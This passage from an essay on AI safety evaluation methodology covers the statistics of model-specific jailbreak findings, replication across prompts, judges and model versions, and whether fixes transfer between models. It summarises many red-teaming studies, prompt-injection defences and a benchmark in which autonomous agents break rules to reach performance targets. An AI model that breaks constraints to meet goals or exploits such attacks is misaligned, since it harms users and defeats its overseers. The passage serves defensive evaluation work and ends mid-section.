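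A tipping point is easy to calculate for a model-specific claim. In the seven-model study, Mistral's contrast between framing and obfuscation differs significantly from the average if the between-model standard deviation is at least 0.57 (treating the average as known). The estimated standard deviation is 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.1, so the difference would remain significant under any plausible amount of shrinkage, though it would still depend on the judge.

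### Tools for AI evaluations

Evaluators no longer have to write such models from scratch. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical Bayesian models to test results. They recommend it especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

Their examples are about models' ability, not attacks on them. The example closest to a model-specific claim used 11,650 runs of four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI agents. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed, and a statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted the results much better than one that did not. More reasoning effort helped both o3-mini and o1 on easy and medium tasks, but helped only o3-mini on hard ones. This difference between the two models is the same kind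 of finding as a fix that works on one model but not another.

Luettgau and colleagues say that their method needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but this claim is too general given the results of Ogle and colleagues. An evaluator who uses the package for safety claims should also examine three of its published choices.

The example comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several kinds of task has separate task terms for each model, but no term for how hard a task is for both. A task that is hard for both would therefore show up as a weakness of each, so the evaluator has to add a shared term before looking for weaknesses specific to one model.

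The priors in that example are also very narrow. Under them, the standard deviation between models, and between one model's results on different kinds of task, is probably below 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for a rate near 50%. Models often differ far more than this in safety tests, although Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative. By a rough calculation, putting the same prior on each model's special weaknesses in the seven-model study would lower the average w for the contrast between framing and obfuscation from 0.89 to about 0.5, and Mistral's distance from the average would no longer be significant. With a prior ten times as wide, the average w would be 0.87. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to check what their priors imply before fitting the model.

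Finally, they treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But an interval from 20% to 80% contains one from 45% to 55% because the evaluator knows little about the first model. The interval for the difference between the models is a much better guide to whether they are equivalent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in February 2026 with a report on similar methods, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on three sets of questions about science, reasoning and general knowledge. They distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. According to *New Report*, NIST's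 summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the test questions but not on all similar questions.

A claim that a model is weak to translated requests covers all such requests, so it needs the second kind of estimate. Keller and colleagues found that when a hierarchical model's assumptions fitted the data, it gave estimates of this kind that were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower confidence intervals.

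They also used the model to estimate how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates had little to do with the question writers' difficulty labels. Attack labels such as "role-play" or "obfuscation" could be similarly poor guides to how prompts affect AI models. If the prompts under one label have little in common in their effects, the term for that kind of attack means little, and an apparent weakness to the whole kind may come from a few prompts. An evaluator can check this by looking at how much the prompt terms vary within each label.

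*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes another tool from the AI Security Institute, which stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials it would have cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% while hardly changing the scores. Its hierarchical model pools the questions within each combination of AI model and task but analyses every combination separately, so it doesn't shrink one AI model's result towards another's. An evaluator could use it to do fewer runs on clear cases and more on a suspected outlier, where extra data does the most to keep shrinkage in a joint analysis from hiding a real weakness.

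## Repeating the finding on new prompts and new versions

Repeating a test gives an evaluator new results, while corrections and shrinkage only reinterpret existing ones. Medical researchers rarely retest subgroup claims, but evaluators can usually repeat a test on an AI model. They can do this in four main ways, and each can expose a different mistake.

| What the evaluator repeats | What stays the same | What a failure to repeat suggests |
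|---|---|---|
| The same prompts on the same version | Everything except random variation | The first result was luck |
| The test with new prompts of the same kind | Model version and judge | The model is weak to a few prompts, not to the whole kind |
| The test with another judge or team | Model version and kind of prompt | The first result came from how someone measured it |
| The test on the model's next version | Prompts and judge | The weakness doesn't belong to the whole model line |

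Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others. The judge that missed curly apostrophes would have made the same mistake on every rerun. If a weakness is missing from the next version, the original claim may still be true of the old version.

### Running the same prompts again

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response received its request's most common label 92.5% of the time.

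Some of this variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but Larsen's judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured a larger effect with four attacks on five open models. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The rates didn't fall at all when they turned off the judge's randomness, so that randomness had caused the whole drop. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another.

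An evaluator should therefore have the judge score the original response again, and separately ask the model for new responses. Setting the model's temperature to 0 is not a substitute for these repeats. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting, and the responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

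A few failed repeats don't show that an attack never works. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence, and a much lower rate is enough for an attacker who can try as often as they like.

### New prompts, new judges and new teams

More runs of the same prompts can't show whether a weakness extends to other prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise that comes from asking the same question again from the noise that comes from which questions the evaluator happened to use. With n prompts and K responses to each, Miller gives the variance of the average result as:

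variance = (variance between prompts + variance between responses to one prompt ÷ K) ÷ n

In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. A second response to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, but even an unlimited number of responses can't cut it by more than two thirds. Adding prompts has no such limit. Ideally, the new prompts come from someone who doesn't know which of the old ones worked.

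An evaluator can check the judge by giving the saved responses to a second judge. Mitra (2026) did this for part of *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models. The second judge, a larger model, agreed with 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts it checked.

Replication by a separate team is a stronger check, because the team also brings its own prompts, settings and code. Separate code matters because a programming error can make a difference look statistically significant. In the first version of Mitra's paper, such an error produced p values of about 0.03 for differences between generations. With three runs per model, the test Mitra used can't give a p value below 0.10, and the corrected paper makes no claims of statistical significance.

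### Exploring on one half and testing on the other

An evaluator with a single set of prompts can still get an honest test by splitting it:

1. Sort similar prompts into groups and assign whole groups at random to two halves.
2. Run the models on the first half and look for anything unusual, in any way.
3. Write down one hypothesis, including its direction, the judge and the statistical test.
4. Run the models on the second half, do that one test and report the result, whatever it is.

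The second half had no influence on the choice of hypothesis, so its p value needs no correction for the comparisons in the first half, even if there were 500 of them. Its estimate is also free of the winner's curse. Stensrud (2026), in *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, recommends the same method for studies of medical records and traces it to the statistician David Cox in 1975. Stensrud also explains that researchers who use the same data to choose and test a hypothesis can get misleading confidence intervals even if they report every change of plan.

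*Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) points out that the first half can also suggest the direction of the effect, which allows a one-sided test on the second half. It recommends keeping related cases in the same half. Otherwise, a prompt in the second half could appear to confirm the finding just because it is nearly identical to one in the first.

The main cost is statistical power. Suppose an evaluator has 400 requests, each in a text version and an image version, and explores with 200 of them. Model A fails on 20% of the text versions and 40% of the image versions, while model B fails on 20% of both. The hypothesis for the second half is that images raise model A's failure rate more than model B's. For an 80% chance of confirming this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of requests needed is about:

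6.2 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four failure rates) ÷ (difference between the two effects)²

If the true difference is 20 points, this gives 6.2 × 0.72 ÷ 0.04, or about 110 requests, so the remaining 200 are more than enough. But the evaluator noticed the difference because it looked large, so the true difference is probably smaller. If it is 10 points, with model A failing on 30% of image versions, the test needs about 430 requests. With 200, it has only a 52% chance of detecting the difference.

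Exploring with 80 requests and testing on 320 would raise that chance to 69%. Stensrud suggests that 10% to 20% of the data is usually enough for planning a study with more than 1,000 people. An evaluator who still has to find the weakness may need a larger share, because with 80 requests the standard error of the difference is about nine points, nearly as large as the difference itself.

Splitting the prompts protects only against chance and selection. Both halves share the same judge, model version and prompt writers, so a problem with any of these will affect both. The method also fails if the evaluator has already seen results for the second half.

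### The same 363 prompt pairs on successive models

Two studies from Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI, show what can happen to a model-specific finding when the next version comes out. In the first, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of harmful requests. Each pair used the same attack strategy, once in text alone and once with an image. Four models answered every prompt once, and 17 raters scored the responses for harm from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5.

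In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) then gave the same pairs to four successor models. Nine raters scored the English responses. The table gives the English failure rates, the share of ratings above 1.

| Earlier model → successor | Text, earlier | Image, earlier | Text, successor | Image, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% | 7.0% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
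| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30.1% | 8.4% | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 45.4% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63.6% | 61.2% | 55.4% | 45.5% |

The order of the four model lines is the same in every column, so the differences in general vulnerability lasted, but the weaknesses to text or images in particular did not. GPT-4o failed on text far more often than on images, while GPT-5 failed on both about equally. Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to images than to text, while Qwen Omni showed hardly any difference. Pixtral had almost no gap between the two in the first study and a gap of about ten points in the second.

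These changes are easy to miss in the averages. On average across the four models, text prompts worked slightly better than image prompts in both studies, and Ford and colleagues describe this as a replication. But most of the gap came from GPT-4o in the first study and from Pixtral Large in the second.

GPT's reported overall failure rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the second figure includes Spanish prompts, which the first study didn't use. In English alone, the rate fell only to 18.1%.

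Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's gap. Even if all the ratings of a response count as one observation, the gap of 21.7 points is more than seven times its standard error. The gap changed by 22.6 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which is more than five standard errors. Chance is harder to rule out for Qwen. Its original gap was 3.8 standard errors, but the change between versions was only 2.4 standard errors, with a p value of 0.015, or about 0.06 after correcting for four model lines. All these results would be less certain if prompts by the same writer were similar to each other.

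The developers may instead have removed the weaknesses through training. Qwen's results fit this explanation, since its failure rate fell by 13.5 points on images and barely changed on text. GPT's results fit only partly. Its failure rate on text fell by 12 points, but its rate on images more than doubled, which a fix for text attacks would not explain.

The gaps may also have been specific to the individual models rather than shared across each model line. Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni are different products that share a brand, and Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B. GPT-4o's low rate on images could have come from a filter around the model or from trouble understanding some of the images, and neither would necessarily carry over to GPT-5.

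The two studies can't separate these explanations, because the models, the raters and the dates all changed together. An evaluator would have to run old and new versions side by side with the same raters, ask for several responses to each prompt and add new prompts. Testing the versions in between would also help. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, found that the gap between working code and secure code first widened and then narrowed for models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have suggested steady improvement.

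### Does the ranking change in Spanish?

The second Appen study also tested Mexican Spanish translations of the prompts. Pixtral Large's failure rate fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. Ford and colleagues conclude that Qwen overtakes Pixtral as the most vulnerable model in Spanish, and that English tests can't reveal this.

A Bayesian mixed model of the ratings, with a term for each prompt and each rater, puts Qwen's odds of failing in Spanish at 1.29 times Pixtral's, with a 95% interval from about 1.17 to 1.41. But nine Americans rated all the English responses and nine Mexicans rated all the Spanish ones, so every difference between the languages is also a difference between two groups of raters.

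Ford and colleagues reply that if one group were simply more lenient, all the models' rates would move in the same direction. This rules out uniform leniency, but raters can also be more lenient about some models' responses than others'. If the Mexican raters needed to see slightly more harm before giving a 2 instead of a 1, the failure rate would fall most for the model with the most borderline responses. That may well be Pixtral, since the American raters agreed with each other on 52% of its scores, compared with 71% of Qwen's. The statistical model can't correct for this, because it assumes a strict rater is equally strict with every model.

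The interval is also probably too narrow. Nine people rated each response, but the statistical model has no term for the individual response, so it treats their ratings as more independent than they are. Qwen's lead of 3.6 points in Spanish would be more than four standard errors if all the ratings were independent, but about 1.5 (p = 0.15) if the nine raters always agreed. The Spanish raters agreed fairly well, so the correct figure is probably closer to 1.5, although comparing the two models prompt by prompt could make the estimate more precise.

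There is much better evidence that Pixtral's large lead in English disappears in Spanish, at least with these raters. The two models' changes from English to Spanish differ by 23 points, which is more than six standard errors even on the cautious count. Having bilingual raters score the responses in both languages could show whether the language or the raters caused this. These studies can't show whether the earlier versions follow the same pattern, because the first study had no Spanish prompts.

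### How long a finding lasts

Other model lines have changed just as abruptly. Mitra used an automated search to find attacks on each Gemma generation and counted how many produced harmful responses. For cybercrime, the rate was 83% on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. However, the rate could vary widely between searches on the same model. Three searches for copyright violations by Gemma 4 gave rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. An evaluator who ran only one search on each version could easily mistake this variation for a change in the model.

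Overall failure rates don't always fall in newer versions either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether agents break rules to reach a performance target, using the same 40 scenarios on nine pairs of older and newer models. The rate of rule-breaking fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

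A model can also change without a new name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. The developer may alter the model itself, its hidden instructions, its filters or the system that decides which model answers. All nine providers in the study offered names for particular versions, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one version. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the same system as in the published safety tests.

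Even openly announced changes can make an old result hard to interpret. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months, so a failure rate for "deepseek-chat" means little without a date. A model's host matters too, since Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Abraham and Bucknall measured what providers disclose, so their results don't show how often silent updates happen or how much they affect safety.

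Sometimes an evaluator can no longer repeat a test because the model has been withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's service listed it until September. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone who keeps a copy can run the same version years later.

For a hosted model, an evaluator can rerun a fixed set of prompts periodically to check whether the finding still holds. A small set will detect only large changes. With 100 independent prompts, a comparison of two dates has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to about 38%, and will usually miss a rise to 25%.

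## Deciding whether a model needs its own fix

A weakness can appear again on new prompts and under a second judge and still not justify a bespoke fix, meaning one designed or tuned for a single model, because the fix that the developer gives all its models may remove it. A bespoke fix makes sense only if it works better than the common fix on the affected model but not on the others. If it works better on the others too, all of the models should get it.

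Cancer researchers test tailored treatment in a similar way. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes biomarker-strategy trials, in which investigators randomise patients to two groups. Doctors use a test result, such as the presence of a mutation, to choose treatment in one group but not in the other.

The SHIVA trial matched drugs to mutations in patients' tumours. According to *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine*, patients on matched drugs went a median of 2.3 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 2.0 months on conventional treatment (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.19). Choosing drugs by mutation brought no clear benefit, even though the mutations were real. Better matching might still have worked, because many of the matches had little biological rationale and about 80% of patients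 received one of only two kinds of drug.

### The comparison that tests the claim

An evaluator can test the suspected model and at least one other under no fix, the common fix and the model's own fix. The evaluator should also try the suspected model's fix on the other model, as in this invented example of failure rates:

| | No fix | Common fix | Model B's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 60% | 25% | 10% |
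| Model A, if B's fix is better in general | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Model A, if B's fix has an advantage only on B | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Model B's fix cuts B's odds of failure to a third of what they are with the common fix. In the second row, it helps model A nearly as much, so the developer should use it on both models. Only the third row supports giving model B its own fix. If the runs are independent, the evaluator needs about 97 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 10% on model B. Showing that the fix's advantage is larger on B than on A takes about 160 runs per condition.

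Both fixes should get the same amount of tuning. If a team tries 200 versions of the bespoke fix and one version of the common fix, the bespoke fix may perform better just because it was tuned more.

The final comparison also needs fresh prompts, because of the winner's curse. If a team tests 220 versions of a fix on 99 prompts, and the model's true failure rate is 25% with every version, the best-looking version will appear to have a failure rate of only about 13%, assuming independent chance errors.

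Finally, the evaluator should include harmless requests, because a fix that makes a model refuse everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones.

### A common fix that worked on most of seven models

Models can respond to different parts of a fix and still benefit from the same fix. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) tested instructions against a failure called internal safety collapse on seven models from seven developers. The average rate of unsafe responses was 71.2% with no fix, 55.0% with a general safety instruction and 8.0% with an instruction written for this failure.

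They then removed parts of the instruction for three of the models. One part prescribes a fixed refusal message, and another requires the model to leave certain fields blank.

| Unsafe responses | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 90.7% | 82.3% | 69.3% |
| Full instruction | 4.0% | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| Without the fixed refusal | 81.7% | 2.7% | 40.3% |
| Without the blank fields | 3.0% | 23.3% | 50.3% |

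The full instruction comes within about a point of the best version on every model, so tailoring it to each model by removing parts would gain almost nothing. Someone who tested only the version without the fixed refusal could have concluded that Grok needs its own fix, because that version hardly works on Grok but works very well on Kimi.

MiniMax and Gemini 2.5 Pro (17.0%) still failed fairly often with the full instruction, so they are the obvious candidates for their own fixes, but a stronger common fix might work as well. Pan and colleagues suggest adapting the instruction to each model but did not test this.

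They also didn't test harmless requests. The instruction covers tasks that call for "harmful, toxic, or anomalous content", so it might stop a model from making up harmless but unusual data to test an error detector.

### When side effects differ between models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included harmless requests when they tested 11 defences on six small open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. The table shows two of these defences. PriorityGoal adds safety instructions, and Self-Defend has the model examine the request before answering.

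| Model | Harmful requests accepted, no fix | With PriorityGoal | With Self-Defend | Ordinary requests refused, no fix | With Self-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 25.6% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
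| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 18.6% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 36.6% |

Self-Defend is a good shared fix if you consider only harmful requests. It was the best of the 11 defences on five models and within a point of the best on DeepSeek. But it made Mistral refuse about two thirds of ordinary requests, compared with 4.4% for Llama.

The common fix cures Mistral's weakness, but Mistral may still need a different one because of the side effects. PriorityGoal is one candidate. With it, Mistral accepted 10.6% of harmful requests and fully refused none of the ordinary ones. This choice would need a fresh test, because it comes from looking through the results for all 11 defences.

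PriorityGoal also seems to produce a real reversal. It cut Phi's acceptance of harmful requests by 24 percentage points and raised Llama's by 18. By my calculation, both changes would remain significant after correction for all 65 combinations of defence and model. But PriorityGoal also cut Llama's accuracy on maths problems from 81% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues counted every request that the model did not reject as accepted, so some of Llama's acceptances may have been confused responses rather than real help.

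### A map of 82 models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran the largest study of how fixes transfer between models, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models that responded similarly are close together on the resulting map.

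The fix was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. Helm and colleagues collected 220 such examples and tested each one on 23 source models, using 99 attacks. For each source model, they chose the example that lowered the attack success rate most. They then tested the chosen examples on other models, using 550 attacks. Some attacks appeared in both sets, but leaving them out did not change the results.

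The chosen examples worked less well the further the target model was from the source model. When Helm and colleagues sorted the pairs of models into ten groups by distance, the correlation between distance and the average reduction in attack success was −0.88 under a keyword judge and −0.82 under an AI judge. Averaging within groups hides the variation between individual pairs, so distance predicts the result for a single pair less well than these correlations suggest. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. On a two-dimensional version of the map, it was only −0.44 under the keyword judge, which could be chance (p = 0.20).

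Across 51 target models, taking the example from the nearest source model reduced attack success more than taking it from a random one. The difference was 3.8 points under the keyword judge and 1.4 points under the AI judge. The keyword judge probably exaggerates the benefit, since it put the models' average attack success rate at 51%, compared with 23% under the AI judge.

Sharing a provider was a poor guide to which source model's examples would work on a target model. For the 30 target models with at least one source model from the same provider, examples from those source models worked no better than examples from random ones under the keyword judge. Examples from the nearest source model beat same-provider examples by 4.1 points under the keyword judge and 0.9 under the AI judge.

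Three well-chosen source models achieved 93% (keyword judge) and 99% (AI judge) of the reduction from all 23, measured on the 15 targets that had received every source model's example. Helm and colleagues conclude that a few source models capture most of the benefit of tuning a fix for every model. But these percentages only compare three source models with 23. The researchers did not tune an example for each of the 15 targets, so nobody knows how much better that would have been.

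A comparison with a single common example is more informative:

| Example given to the 15 target models | Reduction, keyword judge | Reduction, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| From the nearest of 23 source models | 27.6 points | 15.0 points |
| From the nearest of three source models | 25.8 points | 14.9 points |
| The best single example, given to every model | 28.2 points | 15.0 points |

Giving every model the same example worked as well as using the map to choose one for each model. This comparison slightly favours the common example, because Helm and colleagues identified it from results on the same 15 models. Even so, the study is better evidence for finding one good common fix than for tailoring. Using the map beat a random choice by 3.8 points, but a developer can also do better than random by giving every model an example that has worked well on many others.

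The results were similar for 100 versions of one Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The nearest source version beat a random one by just one point, and 10 of the 21 source versions had the same best example.

As a side effect, the source models' own tuned examples reduced their compliance with harmless requests from 73% to 41% under the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% under the AI judge. Harmful responses to new attacks fell by about the same amount. The examples therefore seem to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

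Helm and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to other kinds of fix, such as filters, or to other sets of examples. They could probably have added the missing comparison cheaply. The experiment's 1.5 million or so model calls cost about $1,000, so testing all 220 examples on one more model would cost about $15 at the average price per call.

### Fixes that transfer badly

Longer instructions can transfer much worse than a single example. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) developed instructions for detecting prompt injection in student essays graded by an AI model. One program kept improving the attacks while another improved the defence. The researchers then tested the defence on 143 essays containing real attempts by students to manipulate the grader, and on 100 honest essays.

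After eight rounds of development on GPT-4.1-mini, the instructions detected 84% of the manipulated essays on that model and 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they detected only 39% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. Liu and colleagues also developed instructions separately on the two weaker models, for four rounds:

| After four rounds | Manipulated essays detected | Honest essays wrongly flagged |
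|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, instructions from GPT-4.1-mini | 21% | 0% |
| Flash-Lite, its own instructions | 89% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, instructions from GPT-4.1-mini | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, its own instructions | 34% | 6% |

With its own instructions, Flash-Lite detected four times as many manipulated essays as with the transferred ones, which is the strongest evidence here that a fix can need tailoring. But it also wrongly flagged 19% of honest essays, compared with none under the transferred instructions. Rewording the transferred instructions to make the model flag essays more readily might have closed part of the gap in detection. Liu and colleagues also don't report how Flash-Lite's instructions perform on other models, so those instructions may work better on other models too.

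Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, found that a simple defence transferred better than a refined version of it. In their simulations, one AI agent holds private information and another tries to get it. They scored leaks from 0%, if nothing leaked, to 100%, if everything leaked in the agent's first action. They developed a defence on GPT-4.1-mini, searched for an attack that beat it and then refined the defence against that attack.

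The first defence cut leaks sharply on five of the six models tested, and from 69.1% to 29.3% on the sixth, GPT-4.1-nano. Against the newer attack, the refined defence cut leaks from 42.2% to 7.1% on GPT-4.1-mini and also helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the other three models it added practically nothing:

| Leak score against the newer attack | First defence | Refined defence |
|---|---|---|
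| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models can't follow such detailed instructions. These models also had less room to improve, because the newer attack was tuned to beat GPT-4.1-mini and already worked less well on them.

Another of their experiments shows that a fix can fail because it was tested against weak attacks, even if it was developed on the right model. They repeated the search for a refined defence with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano as the defending agent, then tested the result on GPT-4.1-mini. It left a leak score of 23.3%, compared with 7.1% for the original. One could easily blame this on developing the defence on the wrong model, but when they kept GPT-4.1-mini as the defender and used the smaller model only as the attacker, the resulting defence did almost as badly, at 20.7%.

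Outside safety, too, prompts tuned for one model have mixed effects on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), such prompts improved average accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 model pairs and lowered it in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), such prompts lowered other models' accuracy on a language test by an average of 1.4%.

Niloy and Rahaman's paraphrase defence seemed to help one model but not another. They advise developers to test each defence on the model that will use it. The AEGIS results support this advice. But a developer can test one fix on 20 models, and needs to consider a different fix only for models where the first one fails.

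### Weighing probability, harm and cost

A developer rarely has conclusive evidence, so the decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Without further testing, a bespoke fix is worth building if:

probability that the claim is true × harm it would prevent > cost of the fix

Choosing a model-specific fix assumes that it will work better on that model than the common fix. This is less likely than the weakness being real. The decision weighs the harm that the common fix would not prevent against the work of designing the specific fix, maintaining it and retesting it on each new version, and against any harmless requests that the model newly refuses.

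Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model's special weakness is real and, if it is, a 25% chance that the model needs its own fix. The overall chance that it needs its own fix is then 20%. The fix costs $150,000 and will prevent $500,000 worth of harm if the model needs it. For $10,000, the developer can first run the comparison described above, which has an 80% chance of indicating that the model needs its own fix if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

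| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the common fix | | $0 |
| Build the bespoke fix now | 0.20 × $500,000 − $150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Test first, and build only if the test confirms the claim | 0.16 × $350,000 − 0.04 × $150,000 − $10,000 | $40,000 |

In the last row, 0.16 is the chance that the claim is true and the test is positive, and 0.04 is the chance that the claim is false and the test is positive. Testing first is the best choice. A positive result would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 80%, and a negative one would lower it to 5%.

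If the harm were $5 million, the developer should build the fix without waiting for the test, because the result could not change the decision. Even after a negative test, a 5% chance of preventing $5 million in harm is worth $250,000, which is more than the fix costs.

Health economists use the same reasoning, called value-of-information analysis, to decide when more research is worth its cost. *PD144 Uncertainty In Precision Medicine* (Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the choice between personalised treatment and the same treatment for everyone. *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* warns that dividing patients too finely on limited evidence makes results too uncertain to guide decisions. A developer with a separate fix for each of 20 models would have the same problem, because each fix would rest on little data. Each fix would also need retesting after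 every update.

The probabilities in such a calculation are partly guesses, so the developer should check whether other plausible values would change the best choice. In the example, building immediately breaks even at a 30% chance that the claim is true, so a developer who is unsure whether the chance is 20% or 40% has a good reason to run the test.

### Temporary patches

One objection to waiting for a full comparison is that attackers can exploit a known vulnerability in the meantime. Helm and colleagues point out that defenders have to block many kinds of attack, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

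This is a good reason to patch the vulnerability quickly, but a temporary patch requires much less evidence than a lasting claim that the model needs its own fix. For a patch, the developer has to confirm that the attack works repeatedly, that the patch stops it on this model, and that the model still answers most harmless requests. None of this depends on how other models behave. Because models often share weaknesses to attacks written in ordinary language, the developer should also try the attack on its other models and patch any that fail.

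Even an urgent patch needs the quick check on the model itself. Llama accepted more than three times as many harmful requests with PriorityGoal as without it, even though PriorityGoal looks like a safe precaution.

A patch may also stop working when attackers adapt. Zhang and Yang's first defence cut the leak score from 76.0% to 2.5% on GPT-4.1-mini, but the next round of attacks raised it to 42.2%. The same can happen to a model-specific fix, so the evaluator should let attackers adapt to both it and the shared fix before comparing them.

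The developer should set a date for reviewing the patch and keep an unpatched copy of the model for testing. Without that copy, nobody can measure the model's failure rate with no fix or with the common fix alone. If the common fix turns out to be better, the developer can remove the patch. Without these reviews, patches accumulate, and each one may make the model refuse more harmless requests.

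## Reporting a model-specific claim

Developers choosing a fix often rely on someone else's evaluation, and they can check its conclusions only if it reports enough detail. For example, readers can test Niloy and Rahaman's claim about the paraphrase defence because the study gives counts for both models with and without the defence. Medical journals and regulators have had rules for reporting subgroup claims for about two decades. AI evaluators have some general guidance, but little of it covers claims about a single model.

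### What medical journals and regulators ask for

*Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) sets out the New England Journal of Medicine's guidelines for authors. Under these guidelines, authors should say how many subgroup analyses they planned, how many they added later and how many of each they are reporting. They should use interaction tests, give the effect and its confidence interval in each subgroup, and explain how they dealt with the number of tests. A subgroup result belongs in the abstract only if it concerns the primary outcome, the authors planned the analysis, and they interpret it together with the other planned analyses. With this information, readers can themselves correct for the number of tests.

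CONSORT, a checklist that many journals require for reports of randomised trials, has similar items. Authors who follow its 2025 edition describe their subgroup analyses and say which ones they planned in advance. They also say where to find the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan, so that readers can check which analyses were planned.

In its *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019), the European Medicines Agency asks companies seeking approval for a drug to discuss, before the trial, which patient characteristics might plausibly change the drug's effect. If the effect differs between subgroups, the agency considers biological plausibility and evidence from other studies as well as the statistics. It is especially sceptical when a company argues that a drug that failed overall worked in one subgroup.

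All three documents cover what investigators should disclose or discuss. ICEMAN, the instrument that Sherry and colleagues used on cancer trials, is meant to help readers decide whether to believe the claim.

### How ICEMAN grades a claim

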